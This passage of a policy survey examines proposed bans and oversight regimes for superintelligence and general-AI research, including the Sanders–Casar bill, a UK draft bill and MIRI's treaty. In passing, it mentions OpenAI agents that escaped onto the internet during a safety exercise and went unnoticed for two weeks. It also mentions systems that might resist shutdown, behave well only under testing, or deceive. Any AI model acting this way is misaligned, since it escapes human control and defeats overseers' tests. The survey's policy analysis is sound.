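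Some people in the AI industry support the bill. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a personal capacity, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. These endorsements show that some people who know the technology well take the danger seriously, but they don't show how many of their colleagues agree. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake" that would hold back medicine and science.

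According to the same story, the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump is also firmly opposed. He told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and said that he would use that word for AI in general because "artificial" makes it sound fake. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order on 29 September to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence".

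The bill had not become law by early December 2026. If both chambers do not pass it before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### Alex Sobel's bill in the United Kingdom

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the British Parliament on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it with support from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement.

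The published draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence by its power to defeat or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. It would be a crime to try to develop such a system, to be reckless about the risk of developing one, or to deploy or operate one. But nobody knows exactly which experiment would produce a superintelligence, so much of the draft deals with what might come before it:

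- **Resources.** The government would register major suppliers of computing power for AI. They would have to record who used it, how much they used and, as far as they knew, for what purpose.
- **Skills.** Developers would have to take precautions, such as filtering training data, against improving a system's ability to hack computers, manipulate people into harmful acts, acquire money or develop weapons and other dangerous technology without meaningful human control.
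- **Accelerants.** It would be a crime to pursue automated AI research, in which AI systems do a large part of the work of developing AI and people do not approve each important stage in advance.

The rule on automated research is aimed at internal use, so a company could break it without releasing anything, by letting its models choose and run the experiments for their successors. The draft also denies a research exemption to anyone who intentionally works towards superintelligence. They could not claim as a defence that the work was meant to be beneficial or was a by-product of research for another purpose.

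An individual could go to prison for life for developing superintelligence or pursuing automated AI research. A company could be fined £18 million or ten per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. A court would have to order the forfeiture of the model and the data, code and hardware behind it, and would normally have to order their destruction. Failing to take the required precautions would lead to a fine and could help to prove recklessness. Inspectors could test a company's models without letting the company watch. Ministers could stop a project for six months at a time if a dangerous skill was approaching a level that threatened national security, even if the company had broken no rule.

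The draft has no express exemption for narrow AI. Suppose a hedge fund improves a program that learns from the markets and invests by itself. Acquiring money independently is one of the listed skills, and the draft treats work designed to improve such a skill as helping to develop superintelligence, an offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A court would probably avoid this result, perhaps by deciding that better trading does not indicate that superintelligence is near. The detailed regulations on precautions would also have to be proportionate to the risk. But the owner of a trading program, which is about as narrow as AI gets, would still have to rely on the judgment of ministers and courts.

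The offences would apply only to activities in the United Kingdom, but they would cover a project if a substantial part of its technical or organisational work took place there. A London laboratory could not avoid them just by renting a data centre abroad. The law would not cover a project carried out wholly in California or China, so the draft would also require the government to seek a worldwide prohibition and hold a ministerial meeting on the subject at least twice a year.

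More than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter on the subject. Sobel belongs to a wider coalition of over 125 parliamentarians who support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. He argues that superintelligence threatens national security, and that Britain should use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to press for international talks.

The government has refused to back the bill, but Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that it is open to narrower measures against national security risks. Sobel introduced the bill as a private member's bill, meaning it did not come from the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament has so little time for them. Sobel's bill had not become law by early December 2026. A more realistic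 use for it is to press ministers to explain what they would do instead.

### Sharing the worry without endorsing a ban

Some people who fear superintelligence do not support the American bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Earlier in September he had called for Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to agree on an "enforceable, verifiable" deal to end the race between their countries. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, also asked for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards.

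Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry relies on voluntary promises in which each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, Roll Call reports. The sponsors point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each said they would stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous, and accuse all three of doing nothing meaningful to keep their word.

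This is a fair reply to a company that wants to regulate itself. It does not answer Steinhauser, who also wants binding limits but would seek them through a deal with China. The sponsors would also pursue such a deal, since their bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. Casar compared this to Cold War agreements in an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*. But most arms control treaties of that period bound both sides at once, whereas the pause would bind American companies from the first day, whatever China did.

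The sponsors' best argument for acting first is that a deal might take years, and companies could build something uncontrollable in the meantime. Trump says that the United States leads China "by a lot", and a country with a long lead can pause briefly and stay ahead. But the bill does not guarantee that the pause would be short. An American pause might also give China less reason to make concessions, although an offer to pause together would be more believable from a country that had already shown it was willing to stop.

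Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act from Representatives Ted Lieu and Moran, would leave companies free to build powerful AI systems but let the government shut down those that threaten national security. In the announcement from Lieu's office, Connor Leahy of ControlAI welcomed the bill but said that the risk of extinction from superintelligence needed more work. An emergency power would restrict companies far less than a ban, because most systems would never trigger it. But someone has to notice the danger in time to use it, and OpenAI failed to notice for nearly two weeks with agents far weaker than a superintelligence. The system must also be unable to prevent the shutdown.

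## The case for overseeing research on general AI, and the rules proposed

An emergency shutdown power helps only after someone has built a dangerous system. Supporters of research oversight want oversight to begin earlier, when there is only a promising result on a small model. Most of them would exempt research on narrow AI and oversee only work that could lead to general AI or superintelligence.

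Suppose three researchers at a university think they have found a way to train language models with a third of the usual computation. They are testing it on small models with eight rented chips, and each test takes about 10²⁰ operations. If the tests go well, they will train one larger model with 3 × 10²² operations and publish the method. The project is unlikely to hurt anyone directly. Even the larger model would use about a three-hundredth of the computation threshold for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill.

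### Why oversee research as well as products

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a draft treaty to prevent anyone from building superintelligence too soon. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that fears superintelligence would cause human extinction. They argue that limits on computing power cannot hold back AI for long by themselves, because AI models also improve when researchers find better ways to use that power. On the historical trend they cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. The university's method would therefore be worth about one average year of progress.

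This is a problem for any law based on training compute. Suppose a government bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and ignores those of less than 10²². If the trend continues, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today will take 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10²² operations in around a week. The government could keep lowering its limits, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think undesirable and perhaps impossible.

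Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of progress. Good ideas spread quickly too. After OpenAI announced its first "reasoning" model in September 2024, university researchers took about four months to add similar abilities to an existing model, for under $5,000. Once a method has been published, regulators cannot withdraw it the way they can shut down a data centre.

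The case for overseeing research matters only to someone who already wants to limit what the most capable models can do. A person who expects mostly ordinary harms from AI, such as unfair rejections of job applicants, has little reason to oversee university research, because a better training method does not directly cause those harms. The same method would also make it cheaper to train useful models, such as those that read medical scans. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", and defend it only as a necessary part of preventing superintelligence.

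### Reporting duties and public funding

The mildest proposals would let researchers carry on as long as they disclosed their work. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the organisation that became MIRI, suggested that the law could require AI researchers to publish their safety strategies and penalise those whose AI caused damage. Researchers would not need their strategies approved before starting work. Yudkowsky thought that most researchers did not want to build dangerous AI and would copy strategies that worked. He did not name a regulator or a penalty for refusing to publish.

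He also said that this approach works only if no single careless project can cause a global catastrophe. If one can, it is not enough for most projects to be safe. Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps in AI ability were likely, so he did not expect the condition to hold. But he also thought that halting a technology usually required an impossible degree of unanimity. He has since become much more willing to try. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the starting point for the MIRI draft treaty.

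The reporting duties that legislators have adopted or proposed more recently mostly concern finished models. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supports an American bill that would require developers to disclose information about their AI systems. In Europe, OpenAI has reported an incident to the AI Office, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the reporting duty has important limitations. Incident reports help other developers avoid the same mistakes, but they reach officials after most of the research is over.

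The three university researchers would have no product to disclose and might have no incident to report. Yudkowsky's rule would require them to write about safety, but they could truthfully write that their method makes models cheaper to train but no safer, and then be free to continue. The report could still be useful, because a regulator who read it would know that any limit based on training compute might soon need to be lowered.

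A government could instead pay for the research it wants. LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, a short overview of the debate, describes two such proposals. The law professor John McGinnis argued in 2010 that governments should not regulate the development of general AI but should fund projects to make it safe. Kaushal and Nolan suggested in 2015 that governments fund general AI projects that meet certain criteria, perhaps through an "AI Manhattan Project". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, wanted a funder to act like a venture capitalist, backing promising safety teams and dropping those that made no significant progress.

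Under these schemes the funding agency sets the conditions, and a researcher who rejects them loses only the money. The prospect of that loss might be enough to redirect three academics, who probably need a grant to rent their chips, but it would have little effect on a large AI company. When McGinnis wrote, he could describe AI research as the work of "institutions no richer than colleges". That description still fits the search for new methods, but not the training of the most capable models.

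### Review boards

In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) consider research on narrow AI, such as mail sorting or spellchecking, "certainly ethical", but research on general AI unethical unless careful safety design comes first. Their main reason is that a general AI could improve itself until it outcompeted humans for the resources they need to live. They add that an AI modelled on the human mind might be able to suffer, in which case some experiments would wrong the AI.

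They propose review boards like those that approve medical experiments. Experts trained in AI and its ethics would read each research proposal and decide whether it was narrow or might lead to general AI. They would readily approve narrow projects. For the rest, measures could range from supervision and limits on funding to a partial or complete ban. The board would encourage safety research unless its risks outweighed its benefits.

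The university project shows how hard this sorting would be. A cheaper way to train language models could help someone build a spellchecker or a general AI. Because it might lead to general AI, the board would probably claim authority over the project, and might then ask for a safety plan, limit the size of the larger model or delay publication. If the board refused permission, the researchers would have to stop. But Yampolskiy and Fox do not propose a penalty or an appeal process, and they acknowledge that the existing boards for medical and social research have limited formal power to enforce their decisions. A private company that needs neither a grant nor a university's permission could ignore the board unless a statute gave the board power over companies.

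A board that judged projects by their stated topic would miss important work. When researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017, they tested it mainly on translation, which would have looked like a narrow application. The board could instead treat almost every general improvement in machine learning as a step towards general AI. That would be safer, but the board would have to review many more projects.

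A review board would also need a standard for adequate safety design. Yampolskiy and Fox preferred mathematical proof but admitted that nobody knew how to prove that an AI would keep its goals as it improved itself. One obstacle is Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability and may prevent an AI from proving that its successor is safe. A board that insisted on proof would have to refuse every project on general AI, so a workable board would need to accept weaker assurances, such as tests of a model's behavior and limits on its access to the outside world.

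When these rules were proposed, every AI fell well short of humans in general intelligence, and a board could have started by overseeing a small, speculative field. As of December 2026, research that might lead to general AI includes most of what the leading AI companies do. This strengthens the case for oversight, but the boards would have to be much larger.

In another early proposal, the American judge Richard Posner suggested a federal board to review scientific projects in dangerous fields and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. Because this test is based on danger rather than breadth, it would catch dangerous narrow projects that Yampolskiy and Fox's test would let through. But the board would have to estimate each project's risk, which may be even harder than judging its breadth.

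Grant Wilson, a lawyer, proposed a treaty under which a body of experts would first decide whether a line of research raised a "reasonable level of concern". If it did, governments would have to regulate the research or even prohibit it temporarily. He also wanted oversight of scientific publications. This could be the most important part of the proposal for the university researchers, because their experiments are harmless but anyone could learn from their paper how to train powerful models more cheaply.

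Little AI-specific evidence supports these proposals, and several come from the same circle of people. Fox was a research associate at the Singularity Institute, now MIRI. Supporters rely heavily on the record of oversight in biology and medicine, which is a separate question.

### Certification and closed testing

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Scherer (2016) was much more worried about whether officials could find the research. A nuclear plant is large, expensive and full of workers, so a regulator knows where it is and who runs it. AI research can be discreet, since it may need only a few people with ordinary computers. It can also be diffuse, with contributors in several countries who have no contract with each other. For example, on one day in April 2015, nine people made nineteen changes to scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code. Those who gave a location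 were in Switzerland, France, India and the United States.

Scherer also calls AI research "discrete", meaning that people can build the parts of a system separately, years apart and without knowing how they will be used. Finally, it is opaque, because a company can keep the workings of its AI secret and a buyer may be unable to detect a flaw. Mechanics, by contrast, understand how a car's 30,000 or so parts fit together.

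Scherer still thought regulation was possible, because large and visible companies were doing more and more of the important work. That prediction was good for training, which now takes thousands of chips for the most capable models. It is less reassuring for research on methods, since the university project needs only three people and eight chips. If the project succeeds, it will also make training a little easier to hide.

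His proposed Artificial Intelligence Development Act would create an agency to certify AI systems as safe. A developer would test its system, then send the agency the results, the complete source code and anything else relevant to safety. The agency would run its own tests and consider the risk of physical harm, whether the system's goals matched human interests, and whether people could keep control of it. It could also certify a system only for certain settings.

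The agency could not ban anything. A company that skipped or failed certification could still sell its product, but would be strictly liable for any harm. A victim could recover the full amount from any company involved in developing, distributing, selling or operating the system, and that company would have to pursue the others for their share. With a certified system, the victim would have to prove negligence. If the companies responsible for a certified system could not pay in full, a public fund would pay the rest.

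Before certification, researchers could test their systems without facing strict liability, as long as they did so in a closed environment. The agency might forbid tests on networked computers, on robots, on systems with access to a 3-D printer, or above a certain level of computing power. OpenAI's lost agents, which got onto the internet during a safety exercise, are a good argument for such rules. But closed tests cannot fully show how an agent will behave on the internet, and the largest models run on networks of chips, so an agency would now have to allow some connections and monitor them closely.

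The university researchers would not need a certificate, because they are not selling anything. Their rented chips are probably part of a network, so the researchers might have to move their work to an isolated machine. They face a greater risk after publication. If a company builds the method into an uncertified product that hurts someone, the victim might argue that the university was part of the chain of development and should pay the full damages. Scherer recognises that it may seem unfair to blame the designer of a distant component. Unless the law protected such designers, cautious universities might stop publishing useful work, including work on safety.

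Scherer also wanted to exempt programs that had been in commercial use for twelve months before the law passed, although the agency could create a separate process to review any that seemed dangerous. In 2016 this would have exempted chess engines and translation software. If Congress passed the same law today, the exemption would cover general-purpose models that went on sale in 2025.

Like liability in general, the scheme is weak against disasters too large for any company to pay for. Scherer partly accepts this, and writes that an approval process like the one for new drugs might be necessary if AI really poses a catastrophic risk. The Sanders–Casar bill is closer to that model, since it would require plans before development and approval before release.

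### Favouring protective research over risky research

Certification would leave researchers free to choose what to work on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed influencing that choice through "differential technological progress". This means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make the dangerous ones safer. For AI, the aim would be to learn how to make powerful systems safe before anyone learns how to build them.

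Grant-makers and review boards can follow this principle without a new regulator. If a funder received applications from the university researchers with the cheaper training method and from a team that wants to detect when a model is lying, it would fund the second team first. The university researchers could look for money elsewhere, unless a board with legal powers applied the same principle and refused them permission.

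Many projects are harder to sort. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, but it also helped turn language models into popular products. The cheaper training method has mixed effects too, because it would let poorly funded safety researchers train more models to study. Yudkowsky suggested a useful test for a similar case, asking whether each technology would help people deal with the other. Better lie detection would help people manage the cheaper and more numerous models that the training method makes possible. The training method would do much less to help people detect lies, so there is a reasonable case for developing lie detection first.

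Researchers have also disagreed about when to develop general AI. Some argued that it was better to develop it early, while computers were still slow, because progress would then be gradual. If the software came late, it could run immediately on an enormous stock of cheap chips. Others thought it reckless to go ahead before anyone knew which designs were safe. The argument for an early start is now much weaker, because that stock of chips already exists.

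### Restricted research under the 2025 draft agreement

The strictest proposal is the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. Each member country would have to prevent the development of superintelligence within its borders, along with any activity that materially advances towards it. The treaty defines superintelligence as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the treaty. Under the Council, a technical body led by a Director-General would run the system from day to day.

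The limits on training depend on the number of operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| New model, above 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Forbidden |

To get approval, a developer would have to show officials all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and agree in writing before training began. The technical body could pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considered safe, even if a run exceeded the usual limit.

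Article VIII would restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, and is meant to restrict as little else as possible. Research for a specific application would stay legal. A team could teach a car to recognise cyclists, for example, but could not look for ways to make general models more capable. The restrictions would start with certain kinds of machine-learning research and could expand if another approach to AI seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

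The Director-General could move this boundary immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and any member could veto it. A quick procedure makes sense in a field where one paper can undo years of careful limits, but it would also let one official restrict a research project overnight. After that, only the United States and China would have a vote, though other countries might join the Council's discussions if invited. Scientists would find the treaty easier to accept if they could appeal to someone independent.

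The research restrictions are meant for exactly the kind of work the university researchers do. The limits on training would not affect their small tests, which use a hundredth of the computation at which monitoring starts. But they could not run the larger model, because monitored runs may use only techniques on an approved list, and a new method would not be on it. If inspectors found the method in the code, they would treat it as evidence of restricted research.

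Enforcing the treaty would require inspectors to watch both chips and people. Any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to be in a declared facility. The university project, with eight chips in an office, would not have to declare them, so officials would have to find it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Each government would have to stop offenders in its own territory. A country that broke the rules or stayed outside the treaty could face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and eventually other measures to disrupt its work.

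The authors acknowledge that their treaty would give up some benefits of AI and create powers that a government could abuse, such as tracking researchers. But they argue that a race to superintelligence is worse for liberty, since it could leave a handful of people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. Their argument is reasonable if superintelligence is both near and controllable by its owners, but much weaker if it is far off, because the surveillance would start immediately and could last for decades.

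The draft is also dated. The proposal set the ban at 10²⁴ operations because models at that level seemed safe with the methods of 2025, though 50 to 100 existing models had already exceeded it. The treaty would leave existing models in use, and those of December 2026 are much more capable. The proposal warned that if a model could do much of the work of AI development, governments would have to control how people ran it as well as how they trained it. Leading companies already use their models for a growing share of their research, so a treaty signed today would need stricter rules on use than the draft contains.

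### Would oversight hand the lead to others?

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the classic objection in the early 1990s. He thought the advantages of automation were so great that a law against human-level AI "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Kaushal and Nolan similarly argued that rules in general give an advantage to any project willing to get round them. On this view, a review board is worse than useless, because it slows down the careful researchers who obey it and lets researchers who ignore it get ahead.

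The risk of losing the American lead to China depends on how long oversight delays research. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Publishing a safety strategy would use up almost none of that time, as would review by a board that clears most projects in two weeks, but a national ban would use up all of it.

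A national board might achieve little by refusing permission for the university project. The method advances the field by about as much as a year of ordinary progress, so a group in another country might well find something as good within a year or so. The board would probably do more good by attaching conditions, such as requiring the researchers to tell regulators about the method before publishing it.

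Supporters of oversight also question how much the lead matters. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it makes little difference which country builds it, but people who think careful developers could control one have a much better reason to want those developers to finish first. The disagreement about review boards is therefore partly about how hard it is to make AI safe, which a board's design cannot settle.

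The MIRI treaty, drafted by Scher and colleagues, is meant to avoid the problem by restricting everyone at once. They think that even a joint American and Chinese halt would gain only a couple of years unless the two countries enforced it worldwide. Negotiating such a treaty could easily take longer than that. In 2012 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt predicted that governments would act only after a "Sputnik moment", a breakthrough that made general AI seem real to the public, and that general AI might then arrive before diplomats finished negotiating. The announcements of September 2026 that AGI had arrived may have been such a moment, and governments have not yet agreed on a treaty. Scher and colleagues would therefore begin with transparency and confidence-building measures between countries, and add the restrictions as political support grew.

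## The case against a separate regime for strong AI

Opponents of a separate regime disagree with each other. Some think general AI is too remote to legislate for, and some think talk of it distracts lawmakers from the people AI already harms. Others would regulate what people do with AI and mostly leave the technology itself unregulated. A few legal scholars instead want rules that cover AI as a whole, starting at the research stage.

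### Is it too early?

In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the Obama White House's National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, agreed with most industry experts that general AI was at least decades away. It therefore concluded that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

The Council based this conclusion partly on a forecast, but it also argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. The government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and fund research on the longer-term ones. An official who learns to check a self-driving car for dangerous faults, for example, gains experience that might help with a more capable system later. The Council could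 also point to a long history of excessive optimism about AI. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty years.

Even people who feared superintelligence approved of parts of the Council's report. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result "very promising" because the Council had acknowledged the risk and recommended research on it. Hibbard (2016) was less pleased in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*. The Council had noted that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing, but he thought the evolution of the human brain was a better comparison.

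Mahler (2022), in *Regulating Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, reached a similar conclusion about European law. He accepted that a general AI might improve itself into a superintelligence with great power over society, but he considered such scenarios highly controversial and uncertain. He therefore wanted lawmakers to put existing narrow AI first.

Mahler cites David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the source of the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can easily change how it develops but doesn't know what harm it will cause. By the time the harm is clear, companies have built businesses on the technology, people depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Twenty years ago, a legislature could easily have set rules for social media, but it had no evidence of how social media would affect teenagers. Legislatures now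 have much more evidence, but they would have to regulate some of the richest companies in the world.

The dilemma does not by itself favour waiting. Regulators who wait learn more about the technology but lose leverage over it, so the right time to act depends on how fast each is happening.

### What ten years did to the argument

In 2016 the Council thought it very unlikely that machines would match people's broad intelligence by 2036. The forecast could still prove correct, but the main reason for it no longer holds. At the time, each narrow problem seemed to need its own methods, and nobody could extend one solution to many problems. The general-purpose models of 2026 do this, so broad AI is no longer a distant prospect, whether or not the best of them count as general AI.

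The claim that the right policies are the same either way is now even harder to defend. It was plausible when nobody had a general system to license or pause. But a pause on the largest models, as in the Sanders–Casar bill, might be essential if the fears are justified and would be very costly if they are not. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea, accept that the policies now conflict. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that publishing powerful models helps society defend itself against ordinary misuse but could also release an uncontrollable system.

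Some who held the early view have changed their position, though not always in favour of regulation. The White House now treats superintelligence as a race the United States is already in, but still opposes strict rules. Mahler wrote before ChatGPT appeared, and the EU has since nearly reversed his order of priorities, mostly by accident. Its duties on general-purpose models have taken effect before those on hiring, which are still to come.

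Other sceptics have not changed their minds. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible, and that making language models larger will not be nearly enough. He also dismisses the idea that AI will find the missing methods by improving itself, which he describes as a story futurists have told since the 1960s.

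There is now some evidence on that last point. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models recently made two years' worth of progress in one year, and that AI assistance caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the work and withheld the most useful evidence from the public, shortly before selling shares. METR also described its estimate as very uncertain. Even if the estimate is right, AI that helps people do research faster is still some way from AI that can do research without them, but the estimate does make Newport's confidence harder to share.

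Supporters of separate rules reply that waiting has become more dangerous. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes waiting for a solution to arrive as "surely reckless". One reason is that some people had expected society to reject autonomous agents until somebody could make them credibly safe, and it did not. This is a strong argument against doing nothing, but it doesn't show that a ban is the right response, since lawmakers could begin with reporting duties and leave harsher measures for later.

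### Laws that take effect when AI reaches a certain point

Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, has a proposal for escaping the dilemma. Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, suggests that legislatures pass rules now that take effect only if AI develops in certain ways. He would use three devices:

- A **trigger** starts a duty when something measurable happens. Once models reached a set score on a test, for example, developers could no longer train them on research about how to exploit human weaknesses.
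- A **sliding scale** makes a duty stricter by degrees. The more capable a medical research model became, the fewer people could use it.
- A **decision tree** contains different laws for different futures. If AI destroyed jobs, unemployment benefits would rise, and if it created them, workers would get better sick leave.

Skladany would sometimes treat specialised and general systems differently. He suggests that more capable chatbots might have to show the reasoning behind their answers, while a program that detects cancer might not. The cancer program does one job and only experts use it, but a chatbot answers almost any question for people who may not notice a mistake.

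The leading AI companies have already made such promises, for example to add safeguards if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Skladany thinks these promises are a good start but not enough, because they don't bind every company, carry no penalties and let each company decide how much safety is sufficient. A statute could fix all three problems. Companies would also know years in advance what they would have to do.

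A separate regime for strong AI needs a legal trigger, which is hard to choose. Suppose that in 2016 Congress had passed a law to create a licensing agency once a general-purpose program scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam. The law would have placed almost no burden on AI companies for years. GPT-4 reportedly achieved that score in 2023, so the agency would have opened just as the technology became important. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the score was very weak evidence of whether GPT-4 could practise law, because the exam rewards memorised knowledge and lawyers spend much of their time on other things. The law would have created the agency in response to a system that was still far from general AI.

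A false alarm of this kind matters little if it only triggers a reporting duty, but it could do great damage if it triggers a ban. Adaptive laws therefore work best for mild measures. They give lawmakers early leverage but still require them to guess which measurement will matter. Skladany replies that legislatures can always amend the rules. They can, but by then the industry may be powerful enough to block the amendment, which is the problem adaptive laws are supposed to avoid.

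A simpler answer is to adopt rules that are useful whether or not superintelligence arrives. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) notes that licences for high-risk systems, transparency duties and international oversight bodies do not assume superintelligence but would help a government prepare for it. Outright prohibitions, by contrast, offer "moral clarity but practical difficulty".

### Does strong AI distract from present harms?

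Epic, an American health software company, built a tool to warn hospitals when a patient was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests. In hospitals, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing partly reflected the doctor's own judgment.

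A law on strong AI would do nothing for these patients, or for most of the people already assessed with software. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about fifty uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, including who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems use simple statistical methods that are decades old. A defendant whom such a program wrongly labels dangerous has a serious complaint, even though the program is far from superintelligent.

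Legislators have limited time, so every hearing on human extinction may displace one on biased or unsupervised decisions. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complains that safety fears "completely hijacked" the debate in September 2026, as they have about once a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause on large AI experiments. The causes this time were the escape of OpenAI's agents and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha thinks talk of rogue minds misdirects public concern and derails lawmaking.

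Some critics add that the distraction benefits technology companies. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep it safe. If the public believes these leaders, it might let their companies write the rules.

It is reasonable to suspect the companies of self-interest when they propose the rules themselves. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all called for more government oversight. But self-interest is a poor explanation for the Sanders–Casar bill, which would stop those companies from developing their next models. A company would probably not want that, whatever it gains by seeming powerful.

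Supporters of separate rules also deny that lawmakers must choose between regulating weak and strong AI. Colorado's law on biased decisions exists alongside California's on catastrophic risk. The objection would be much stronger with an example of a legislature that dropped a discrimination law to work on superintelligence. The EU's delay to its hiring rules is a poor example, because the main cause was a lack of technical standards.

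General-purpose systems now cause harm too. Examples include OpenAI's escaped agents and a chatbot that ranks job applicants unfairly. Strong AI can still take up too much of a legislature's attention, which is a reason to pass the hiring rules promptly but not to exclude general-purpose models from the law.

### Should the law regulate uses instead?

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most developed alternative to a separate regime. By calling AI "normal", they mean that people can keep control of it with familiar institutions. They don't mean that it is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal. In their view, the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from its deployment, so the law should concentrate on what people do with it.

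One argument against a separate regime is based on how slowly people adopt new technology. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people then change how they work to use those products. Forecasts often treat these three stages as one, but the last is slow. Electric generators were in use for nearly forty years before factories became much more productive, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. If AI spreads in a similar way, regulators will have time to deal with each important use as it arrives.

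Their argument about misuse does not depend on speed. A criminal might ask a model to write a friendly email to an accountant. The model cannot tell whether the email is advertising or an attempt to steal a password, because the malicious part of the plan exists only in the criminal's other software. A model strict enough to refuse would be useless to honest businesses. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work better, and they also stop criminals who don't use AI.

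Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by a disobedient AI "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle whether it is. They compare it to the risk from an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a two per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements ruled out a collision. They also expect companies to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system with dangerously poor judgment would fail early.

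The asteroid comparison is helpful, but astronomers do not bring an asteroid closer by studying it, whereas AI companies keep building more capable systems while researchers try to measure the danger. A system that behaves well only during testing would also pass the minor tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but regard this as an engineering problem that AI can help detect.

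Their main policy is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. They want governments to protect whistleblowers, require accident reports and help hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their software. They reject "nonproliferation", their term for policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences to build it or bans on publishing weights, because such policies would leave a few companies in control. A flaw in one company's model could then affect everyone who relied on it.

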